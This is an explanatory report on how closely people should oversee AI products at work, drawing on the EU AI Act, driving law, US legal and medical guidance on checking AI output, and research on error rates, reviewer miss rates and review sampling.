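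- tell employees and their representatives before it uses the system at work;
- tell people when an Annex III system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

A financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law counts as having met the AI Act's general monitoring duty, and it keeps the logs with the documentation those rules already require. An insurer may therefore get the practical detail of monitoring more from its financial supervisor than from the Act.

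These duties fall on the office, not on the handler personally. Her own duties depend on her contract, national law and, in occupations such as law and medicine, professional rules.

### What applies now and what the EU has postponed

The rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. In its October 2026 update, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) counted one published standard, on quality management for providers, with the rest still in development.

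Older products may be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant start date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Two products that pose the same risk could then be subject to different duties because one came out a month earlier. The handler would need to know when each product first went on sale and whether the provider considers an update a significant change, which only the provider can readily tell her.

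Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, and it covers all four products because it is not limited to high-risk systems. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure their staff had a sufficient level of it. Since the amendment, they have had to take measures to support its development, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an "obligation of means". The office has to make a real effort, but it does not break Article 4 merely because one employee still misunderstands a product after training.

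The AI literacy measures required by Article 4 must take account of what staff already know, the context in which they will use the system and the people it will affect. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, adds that organisations should consider the risks of the specific system. Organisations do not need certificates or an AI officer, but the regulator recommends keeping records because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if it leads to harm. On this reading, a general talk about AI would be weak preparation for someone about to oversee automatic payments, though Article 4 does not prescribe a particular course.

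The office may also have a duty to tell people that the chatbot is an AI system. This duty is part of the Act's transparency rules, which FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, has reminded its members took effect on 2 August 2026 despite the delays to other rules. The office's chatbot writes drafts for the handler, who knows what it is, so the duty would be relevant only if the office let the chatbot correspond with claimants directly.

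### How anyone could test compliance

Once Article 14 applies, an auditor will have to decide whether a given arrangement satisfies it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. It is quick and cheap, but an office could satisfy every item with an overseer who never catches a mistake. It is also hard to know where the list should end, since one could add items on the overseer's skills, the length of her shifts and much else.

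In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad output, intervene when they should and override it correctly. This measures the outcome the Act is meant to produce. But it takes time and expertise that small firms rarely have, the results may not carry over to another setting, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it after software updates or changes of staff. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment where a checklist is inconclusive. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, because a deployer can always argue afterwards that it was the best one possible.

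AESIA's guide describes a fairly practical version of the experiment. The provider adds a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer checks whether staff catch them. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, since a planted error in live work could cause harm.

Suppose the office gives the handler 50 memos, ten of which contain a planted error. She rejects eight of the ten flawed memos and four of the 40 sound ones, so she catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound memos. The office needs both figures, because she could catch every error by rejecting every memo. Ten planted errors also give only a rough measurement. Even if she caught all ten, she might still miss about 26% of such errors in the long run, by the method the office used for error-free trials of its products. She may also read more closely when she knows she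 is being tested.

A good result with memos would be weak evidence of how well she watches payments, which requires noticing a strange account number or a repeated transfer. The office would need a separate test for each product that poses a serious risk. A checklist is enough for features that are either present or absent, such as a stop button or a log.

### Driving law, where the duty changes in steps

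Article 14 lets the amount of oversight vary gradually with risk, autonomy and context. Driving law changes the human's duties in steps and defines them fairly precisely at each step.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road constantly and correct the car immediately if necessary. The Cadillac that Singer and Jenness used in their experiment was at this level. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person in the driving seat no longer has to watch the road, but must be ready to take over when the car signals them to. The SAE levels are not law, although some countries' laws make a similar distinction.

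Germany has done so since 2017, in section 1b of its Road Traffic Act. A person using a highly or fully automated driving function is still legally the driver, but she may turn away from the traffic while the function is in use. She must take over without delay if the system prompts her, or if she realises, or should realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the function no longer hold. She must stay alert enough to do this, so she may be able to read her email but cannot go to sleep.

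Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" when an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. She is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives, but she keeps other responsibilities, such as having insurance and being fit to drive. If the car needs her to take control, it issues a transition demand, a warning that gives her a set period to do so. She loses her immunity when that period ends, even if she has not touched the wheel. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it still needs detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so on that timetable no British motorist can be a user-in-charge yet.

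In both countries, a public authority rather than the driver decides which features allow her to stop supervising the car, and her duty depends on whether such a feature is running. A Level 2 system requires her constant attention even if it almost never makes a mistake. This rule is easier to follow than a "commensurate" standard, provided that she knows which feature is on, but it requires an authority that tests systems and decides when people may stop watching them. No authority does this for claims-research assistants, so an insurance office that wanted similar steps would have to define them itself.

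## How much checking lawyers and doctors owe

Unlike lawyers and doctors, the claims handler has no professional body to tell her how closely to read a memo. American bar associations and courts have spent the past few years working out what a lawyer must do with text that an AI product has written. They largely agree on who is responsible for the work, but disagree on how much of it the lawyer has to check and whether a specialised or familiar tool needs less checking.

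Who is responsible for a document and how closely it should be checked are separate questions. A partner in a law firm is responsible for any brief she signs, but she might read a new recruit's draft line by line and an experienced colleague's more quickly. Yuen and Wang (2025), in *Your new co-counsel?*, write that a lawyer is responsible for a false citation whether it came from a junior's mistake or an AI tool's hallucination. Conley (2025), in *Understanding the Duty of Competence for Attorneys Using Generative AI*, compared guidance from US bar associations and likewise found that the attorney remains accountable and cannot delegate her professional judgment to the product.

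### Review that depends on the tool and the task

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national association of lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but state bars often follow the ABA. The opinion interprets the ABA's model rules of conduct, which require a lawyer to bring the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify to meet that standard depends on the AI tool and the task.

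According to the ABA, a lawyer who wants summaries of many long contracts could first read a small subset herself and compare it with the tool's summaries. If those are accurate, she would not necessarily have to read the rest. She may also be able to check less when a tool is made for lawyers or does one narrow job, such as suggesting ideas, particularly if her past use of it gives her good reason to trust the results. But she may not rely on a tool alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims, and she must review its analysis and citations before submitting them to a court.

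In *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024), the Mississippi Bar adopted the passage about tools and tasks word for word, reasoning that there would be no point in using a tool if lawyers had to repeat everything it had done by other methods. The bar's ethics committee advised lawyers to treat the tool as a "virtual assistant" and to "trust but verify" its work, as they would a subordinate's.

*The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance*, published in the National Law Review in May 2026, criticizes both opinions in detail. It objects to "trust" as the starting point for products whose main professional risk is false statements that sound plausible. This objection is partly about tone, since Mississippi tells lawyers to verify anyway. The objection to relying on past experience is stronger, because providers keep changing models, interfaces and safeguards,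 and a lawyer's experience with a tool last week may not predict how it performs today. The ABA opinion lets lawyers rely on their experience with these tools, even though it also calls them "a rapidly moving target".

The article also faults the ABA's contract example for leaving out what would make a sample trustworthy. The ABA does not mention how important the contracts are, how much harm a missed clause would do, whether the subset resembles the rest, or whether the provider might change the tool between the test and the real work. Sample size also matters. By the reasoning the claims handler used in her trial, a tool that summarized 30 contracts accurately could still have an error rate of about 10%.

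Both the ABA and its critic would let the amount of checking vary. The critic's article proposes that lawyers verify outputs "according to risk", and it accepts that testing a subset can support a first pass through a large set of documents. But the critic would let a lawyer check less only because little depends on the output, whereas the ABA would let her check less because the tool is made for lawyers and has worked well for her.

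Mississippi's point about cost is only partly right. A lawyer who reads the ten cases a tool cited has not repeated the research, because much of the work lay in finding those ten among thousands. Reading them will show whether they exist and support her argument, but not whether the tool missed a case that points the other way. To find that out, she would have to redo at least some of the research, which is where a tool she could safely trust would save her the most time.

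### Rules that apply whatever the tool

In September 2025 the California Court of Appeal, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, took a much stricter position on citations. A lawyer had used AI tools to draft his briefs in an employment dispute. The opening brief contained 23 quotations from earlier cases, and 21 of them were fabricated. Most of the cases existed but did not contain the words he quoted, some had nothing to do with the point at issue, and a few did not exist.

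The court published its opinion as a warning. It held that no paper filed in any court should contain a citation that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified", whether it came from AI or any other source. The judges saw nothing inherently wrong with using AI. They compared its output to the work of a law clerk or an intern, which a competent attorney would also check very carefully before filing.

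The lawyer said he had not known that AI could invent authorities. The judges believed him but still sanctioned him $10,000, an amount they called conservative and chose because of his lack of intent and his remorse. They did not make him pay a sanction to the opposing lawyers, partly because those lawyers had apparently not noticed the fabrications either. In November 2025, another district of the California Court of Appeal relied on *Noland* in finding that a second lawyer had failed to show why it should not sanction him for the same thing.

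Florida reached a similar result through its court rules. The Supreme Court of Florida (2026), in *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, now requires everyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, to promise that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The change took effect on 15 June 2026. The rule does not mention AI. Several judicial circuits in the state had issued their own orders requiring people to disclose AI use and certify that their filings were accurate. The court replaced these orders with the single promise and barred lower courts from imposing such requirements.

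Unlike *Noland*, which prescribes what the lawyer must do, Florida's rule prescribes the result. Its wording would let a Florida lawyer have a paralegal or a program check the citations, but she would bear the consequences if the check failed. She also promises that there are good grounds for the document, though only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The promise about citations has no such qualification, so even an honest mistake would seem to breach it, although the judge may decide not to impose a sanction.

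New York's Part 161, which Black (2026) describes in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, requires lawyers and parties who plan to use AI to understand its capabilities and limitations. They must also keep fictitious authorities out of what they submit, and understanding the tool does not reduce how much they have to check.

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which replaced a 2023 version, tells lawyers to review everything an AI tool produces, and to independently verify and correct it, before they submit it to a court. Lawyers must also arrange more oversight for more autonomous systems, and an agent may not file documents or communicate with a court on its own. Lawyers should reassess a system periodically, because updates change it, and when they start using it for a new kind of task. The bar has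 since drafted changes to its rules of conduct in *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*.

These rules conflict less than they first seem to, because *Noland* and the Florida rule apply only to papers filed in court.

| What the AI tool wrote | ABA and Mississippi Bar | *Noland* and the Florida rule | California bar guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
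| Citations in a court filing | The ABA expects review before filing | In California the lawyer reads every case; in Florida she vouches for every citation | She verifies them independently |
| A research memo for a client | Less checking may be enough if the tool is made for lawyers and has a good record with her | Do not apply | She reviews and corrects it with the skill the case needs |
| Summaries of 1,000 contracts | A test on a subset may be enough | Do not apply | The same standard as for the memo, with no allowance for sampling |

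The remaining disagreement is mostly about work no judge will see. A wrong memo can still lead a client to give up a good claim, with no opposing lawyer or court to catch the error. The claims handler's research assistant writes memos of this kind.

### Whether legal tools make fewer errors

The ABA's allowance for less checking of legal tools makes sense only if those tools err less than general ones. When it issued Opinion 512, the ABA cited a Stanford study in which leading commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. General-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time in related work, but the legal tools' error rate was still an odd reason to check them less. The products in that study are now more than two years old.

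In July 2025 the testing company Vals AI put 200 questions about American law to three legal research products, ChatGPT, and lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers for the company's *VLAIR* without knowing who or what had written them. When they gave an answer, the legal products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal products scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction, but there were only 14 such questions, and ChatGPT did no worse on them than on the rest.

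The test has a large gap. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which sell the research tools Westlaw and Lexis, did not take part, and that another provider, vLex, withdrew before publication. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that a lawyer can check an answer's accuracy less carefully because the product is made for lawyers. She might reasonably expect it to give better sources, which would make checking quicker.

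The lawyers in the test scored 69% overall, below all four products, which scored between 74% and 78%. Vals AI thinks this was partly because the lawyers wrote shorter answers that left out some of what the model answers contained. Still, a lawyer who corrects a tool's memo from memory may well make it worse, so she needs to compare it with the statute or the judgment.

The critic's argument about experience has better evidence. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of the model behind free ChatGPT accounts and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The earliest model invented or mismatched around a quarter of its citations. By mid-2024 the rate had fallen to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, but for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, it was 6.57%. A lawyer who had come to trust ChatGPT in 2024 would,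 a year later, have been using a product of the same name that made this error about five times as often.

Even if the product had not changed, she might have learned little from her own experience. If a tool invents 1.23% of its citations, and the errors are independent, the chance that 50 citations in a row are real is 0.9877⁵⁰, or about 54%. At GPT-5.1's rate, a brief with ten citations would contain no invented ones about half the time.

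These rates are lower bounds, because Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. They did not count real cases cited for something the court never decided. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Specialised products do not prevent this. In October 2026 a federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

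Demir also tested how models behave when the right legal authority is missing. The test used 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each citing a case whose holding (the point of law it decided) had been blanked out. The model had to choose the right holding from a list or answer that none of them fitted. For 1,670 passages, Demir had replaced the right holding in the list with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct. Six general-purpose models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of these. This test closely resembles the trial in which the claims handler removed a page from the policy.

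The six were mostly small, cheap models running with little or no reasoning, and none could look anything up, so a full research product may do better. Demir also tried four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, called Jev, wrongly chose a holding in 30% of the 1,670 passages. But it answered "none" in 26% of the passages where the right holding was on the list, while every general-purpose model did so in fewer than 8%. Accepting a general model's answer only when a decision model agreed with it halved the wrong citations but sent more passages to a person. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong citation does compared with the work of an extra look-up.

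Florida's wording seems to permit lawyers to hand the checking itself to AI. Liu and colleagues tested how well AI does this on 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real briefs into which they had inserted errors. Their best system, an agent built on GPT-5 that could search legal databases, caught 84.4% of the false citations. It was good at spotting cases that did not exist, but caught only 52.8% of wrong page references and 83.2% of misstated holdings. Its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its alarms were false, though a few of these may have been real mistakes, since the agent also found errors that the original lawyers had made before such tools existed. It would be useful as an extra check, but a lawyer who relied on it alone would still file some bad citations.

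The evidence favours the strict rule for citations. Specialised tools have not been shown to be accurate enough to be exempt from it, a lawyer's own record with a tool goes out of date, and looking up a case takes little time compared with the harm a false one can do. The implications for contract summaries are less clear, because the time spent reading everything may outweigh the harm from errors.

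### Doctors who disagree with an AI

Medical guidance also leaves responsibility with the professional. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license American doctors, advised in April 2024 that a doctor who uses AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. She should be able to explain why she followed a recommendation, and should document why she departed from one. The advice is not legally binding and does not specify how much checking is enough.

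Doctors often cannot check an AI's output as conclusively as lawyers can check a citation. A lawyer can look up whether a case exists. A radiologist who doubts an AI's finding usually has to look at the scan again and make a judgment, and she may not learn for months whether she was right. If she was wrong, a jury that knows what the AI found may have to decide whether she was negligent.

A team led by researchers at Brown University studied how jurors might do this, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. In it, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, 50.0% held the radiologist liable when an AI had missed it too, and 72.9% did when the AI had flagged it. For the cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. These figures appear in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post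 by AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology.

The radiologist had missed the same abnormality either way, so the AI's output alone made the difference. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the lead author, Michael Bernstein, says that radiologists who miss something an AI found could be worse off than if they had used no AI. This gives them a reason to accept findings they would otherwise reject. Holding doctors responsible for their own judgment could in practice push them to over-rely on AI.

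Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong largely removed the effect. Some participants learned that it had a false discovery rate of 50%, so half of the abnormalities it flagged were not there. Of those who read about the brain bleed, 48.8% then held the radiologist liable for overriding the AI, about the same share as when the AI had missed the bleed too. A low false discovery rate might well make a radiologist who overrode the AI look worse.

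The experiment is a limited guide to real trials because participants read a short written case instead of hearing expert witnesses, and they judged only radiologists who had missed something. It does not show how jurors would treat a doctor who accepted a false alarm and sent a patient for needless surgery. But it suggests that an overseer should keep a dated record of a product's error rates, like the claims handler's page, since she may have to explain why she overruled it.

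How the radiologist works with the AI seems to matter as well. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by the same team, with the same hypothetical patient. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when she looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. When she looked at it twice, 53% did, although she missed the bleed both times. Reading every scan twice would protect radiologists better, but it would use up some of the time that hospitals hope to save with AI.

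## Deciding how much to review for each product

In an insurance office, reading every output even once may take more time than it is worth, so the claims handler has to decide which ones to read. She can compare the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent.

### The review rule

Take a single output, such as a memo. Let *p* be the chance that it contains an error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, *c* the cost of reviewing it, and *d* the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects an error that is there. If nobody reviews the memo, the office loses *p* × *L* on average. If the handler reviews it, the office pays *c* and still suffers the loss when she misses an error, so the average cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Review is cheaper when

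*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the average loss that one review prevents. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Lonkar concludes that no single confidence threshold is best in every case, because errors differ in their consequences and reviewers differ in skill.

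Factories have long had a simpler version of this rule. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) explains that the quality expert W. Edwards Deming divided the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective parts is below that ratio, inspection costs more than it saves. This is the same rule with *d* set to 1, because it assumes a perfect inspector. American courts have used a similar comparison to judge negligence.

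### A week in the insurance office

In the test with planted errors, the handler caught 80% of the flawed memos. Suppose she does equally well with all four products, so *d* is 0.8, and that an ordinary week looks like this:

| Product | Outputs | Error rate (*p*) | Loss per error (*L*) | Cost of a review (*c*) | Loss one review prevents | Net gain from reviewing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
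| Document sorter | 2,000 | 1% | $20 | $1 | $0.16 | −$1,680 |
| Claims-research assistant | 200 | 10% | $500 | $15 | $40 | $5,000 |
| Letter-drafting chatbot | 400 | 5% | $50 | $4 | $2 | −$800 |
| Payment agent | 100 | 0.5% | $20,000 | $10 | $80 | $7,000 |

Reviewing everything would cost $7,600 and prevent losses of $17,120, a net gain of $9,520. Reviewing a random half would gain $4,760. Reviewing only the research assistant and the payment agent would gain $12,000, because the office would no longer spend $3,600 to prevent $1,120 of losses from misfiled post and bad letters. The payment agent needs full review and the chatbot does not, even though the payment agent is the most reliable of the four products and the chatbot errs ten times as often.

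The handler seldom knows *p* exactly, so it helps to work out the error rate above which review saves more than it costs, *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*). This is 6.25% for the sorter, 3.75% for the research assistant, 10% for the chatbot and 0.0625%, or one payment in 1,600, for the payment agent. She can also apply a product's threshold to part of its work. After her trial, she estimated that the research assistant's error rate on burst pipes was at most 3%, which is below its 3.75% threshold, so she could stop reading those memos, but she should still read every flood memo.

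Reviewing a random half of a product's outputs works poorly because it treats them all alike. If one is worth reviewing, so are the rest. Partial review makes more sense when the handler can tell which outputs are riskier, for instance from the product's stated confidence. Accuracy is a poor guide to how much selective review a product needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

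If the handler's time costs $1 a minute, she needs about 17 hours to review the payments and 50 to review the memos. Together that is more than a working week, on top of her own cases. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a reviewer who can take only a limited number of cases should start with those where review saves the most. Here those are the payments, which also take less time to review than the memos. But each memo she leaves unread costs the office an average of $25, so the office would do better to find a second reviewer.

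The value of *c* also rises when other work is waiting. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose missed errors come back later as extra work. As the queue grows, every minute of review delays more cases, and it becomes rational to let riskier drafts through unread. An office that worked out *c* in a quiet month may therefore find its staff checking much less in a busy one, even if no one has been careless.

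A longer review usually catches more, so the handler also has to decide how long to spend on each output. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, assumes that the chance of having found an error after *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*), where *k* is the average time it takes to find one. If repairs take little time and *L* is in minutes, the best reading time is

*V* = *k* × ln(*p* × *L* ÷ *k*)

Beyond the best reading time, another minute of review costs more than it is likely to save. If 15 minutes with a memo catches 80% of errors, *k* is about 9 minutes and the best reading time is about 16 minutes, close to what the handler already spends. For a payment, the best reading time is about 17 minutes, but she spends 10. The formula assumes a particular curve, and Lijo found that other curves give different reading times.

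In this model, a more accurate product saves the office time but does not necessarily leave fewer errors in the finished work. As the product improves, the reviewer spends less time reading, and errors get through at the same rate as before until the product is good enough to need no review.

### Reviewers miss more when errors are rare

The week's figures depend heavily on the assumption that the handler catches 80% of errors. In her test, a fifth of the memos had planted errors, but only one payment in 200 is wrong, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

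Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. About 1% of the scans in that work showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work. The session took place in a laboratory, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole difference. The radiologists probably didn't miss cancers in ordinary work for lack of motivation, since they thought the inserted patients were real.

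Other studies have found higher miss rates. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports that students looking for cancerous blood cells missed 51.1% of them when one cell in ten was cancerous. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold as the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for professional baggage screeners.

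Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that none was present, but their ability to tell a target from other items did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The average effect may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

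These studies are of images, and checking a payment against a claim file is a different task, but reviewers of AI-written text and ratings also catch well under 80% of errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. If the handler did no better with memos, reading one would cost $15 and prevent about $12 to $17 of losses, so it would hardly be worth doing. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors planted in AI ratings of teaching videos and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They often recognised a bad rating without changing their own, and only corrected errors count towards *d* in the review rule.

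Nobody has measured *d* for the handler's payments. If she caught 70% of the errors, the share of cancers that the radiologists found at work, each $10 review would prevent $70 of losses and she should continue. If she caught 10%, each review would prevent $10 of losses, which is what it costs. The office would spend $1,000 a week to save $1,000, and would still expect to lose $9,000.

### Caps, second signatures and planted errors

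When detection is that poor, the office should limit the damage an error can do. If the agent needs approval to pay more than $2,000, an error in a payment it makes alone costs at most $2,000. The expected loss on such a payment falls from $100 to no more than $10, however attentive the handler is. Payments above the cap still need approval, but there are fewer of them, so she can spend longer on each. The office also needs a cap on the daily total, in case the agent makes the same small payment many times.

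A second signature is useful if the second person does a different check. If two people look at the same screen and each independently catches 10% of errors, together they catch 19%. The second review then costs another $10 and prevents $9 of losses. It would probably prevent much more if the second person entered the account number and amount from the claim file without seeing the agent's entries, and the payment system compared the two sets of entries.

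Research on whether a second reviewer helps is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a second reader reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it did not. Adding reviewers can increase misses if they decide by majority vote. In the blood-cell experiment, the majority vote of seven students missed more of the rare cancerous cells than the average student did, because most of them made the same mistake. Requiring two signatures on a payment is safer than putting it to a vote, because either signer can block it.

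The office can also try to raise *d* by planting errors. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the displays. In some blocks they added displays that always contained a T, or a short run in which half did, and told the students afterwards whether they had found it. The students then found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any more false alarms. Another experiment, with two kinds of target, suggested that planted cases help only with targets that resemble them. Planting duplicate payments might therefore do little to help the handler spot a changed account number.

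Airports already test screeners in a similar way. Software adds images of guns or explosives to the scans of passengers' bags and records which screeners miss them. Screeners learn immediately that the threat was fictitious. An office that planted false payments to test its reviewers would need its payment system to block every one of them. Even with that safeguard, the test would go against the Spanish regulator's advice to keep deliberate errors out of live work altogether.

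Feedback on their results also affects how reviewers perform. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every item whether they were right made them even more likely to say that no target was present, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Labellers missed fewer of these when 50% of the practice cells they got feedback on were cancerous than when 20% were. A handler who mostly hears that the payments she approved were fine may therefore become worse at noticing a bad payment.

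### Sampling the products nobody reviews

The office is right to leave the sorter's post unreviewed only while its error rate stays below 6.25%, and without checking, it won't know when the rate rises above that. Papadakis, who tested Deming's rule on manufacturing cases in 1985, points out that the rule assumes continuous monitoring of a stable process. In several of those cases, the process never became good enough for full inspection to stop.

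The handler can monitor errors by checking a random sample. Suppose she carefully checks 60 of the sorter's 2,000 items each week, at a cost of $60, and returns to full review if she finds three or more errors. At the usual error rate of 1%, she would find that many by chance in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the rate rose to 6.25%, she would have about a 73% chance of noticing in the first week and a 93% chance within two. The chatbot is harder to monitor because its usual error rate is already half the rate at which review would be worth its cost. In a month's sample of 160 letters, she would expect 8 errors at the usual rate and 16 at the higher one, so she needs to combine several weeks of results before deciding.

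The sample has to include outputs that nobody suspects. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of American food-aid payments, with AI flagging cases for people to check. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if people reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if people also did ordinary review, which covers unflagged cases too.

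Sampling may also help keep people in the habit of checking. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates a group of people who get reliable information about an AI product only when they verify its answers. When they could see colleagues using answers unchecked, they verified less, and the whole group could come to rely on the AI too much. Making verification visible reversed this. This is only a simulation, but posting the weekly sample results where the whole office can see them takes little effort.

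The handler can use the same counts to decide when to change a product's level of review. A new product starts with full review and moves to sampling once the handler is 95% confident that its error rate is below the rate at which review becomes worthwhile. By the 3/*n* rule, 48 items without an error would be enough for the sorter. The chatbot is unlikely to avoid errors entirely, but 8 errors in 150 letters would put the upper limit on its error rate just under 10%. The payment agent would need about 4,800 payments without an error, almost a year's worth, and has practically no chance of achieving this at its present error rate.

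Increasing a product's review again should take much weaker evidence than reducing it did. A bad sample, a single severe error, an update or a new kind of work should be enough. Baudin recommends this approach for suppliers with excellent records. If a supplier has delivered three defective parts in a million, one more is reason enough to inspect everything until the supplier has fixed the problem. Lijo's model also supports this approach. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate tenfold loses about 34 minutes per task, counting the later consequences of missed errors, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses about 7.

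Lijo also tested AI reviewers for over-trust, using briefs of nine figures each. When the instructions gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may not react as strongly to a stated number, but an outdated error rate on the handler's page could mislead her in the same way.

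### How bank supervisors sort models

Banks have faced a similar problem for years, since a large bank may use many statistical models to set prices, estimate losses and detect fraud. In 2011 American bank supervisors issued guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. Banks relied heavily on this guidance until three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

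The Federal Reserve's current *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for banks to judge each model's materiality, without numbered tiers. Materiality depends on the model's exposure (how much business its output affects) and its purpose (for instance, whether the bank uses it to meet regulatory requirements). For an immaterial model, a bank may need only to list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. More material models warrant more comprehensive and rigorous oversight, including "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to criticise a model and senior enough to get it changed.

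In the insurance office, the sorter would be immaterial and the payment agent material, much as in the worked example of one week. The weekly sample of post corresponds to the monitoring the agencies recommend for immaterial models. When a bank has to use a model before it has finished validation, the agencies also suggest limits on the model's use, and the payment cap is a limit of this kind.

Sophistication matters somewhat in this scheme because the agencies count complexity as part of a model's inherent risk. But a bank can treat a complex model as immaterial if little depends on it, and a sound, accurate model can be high-risk if people misuse it.

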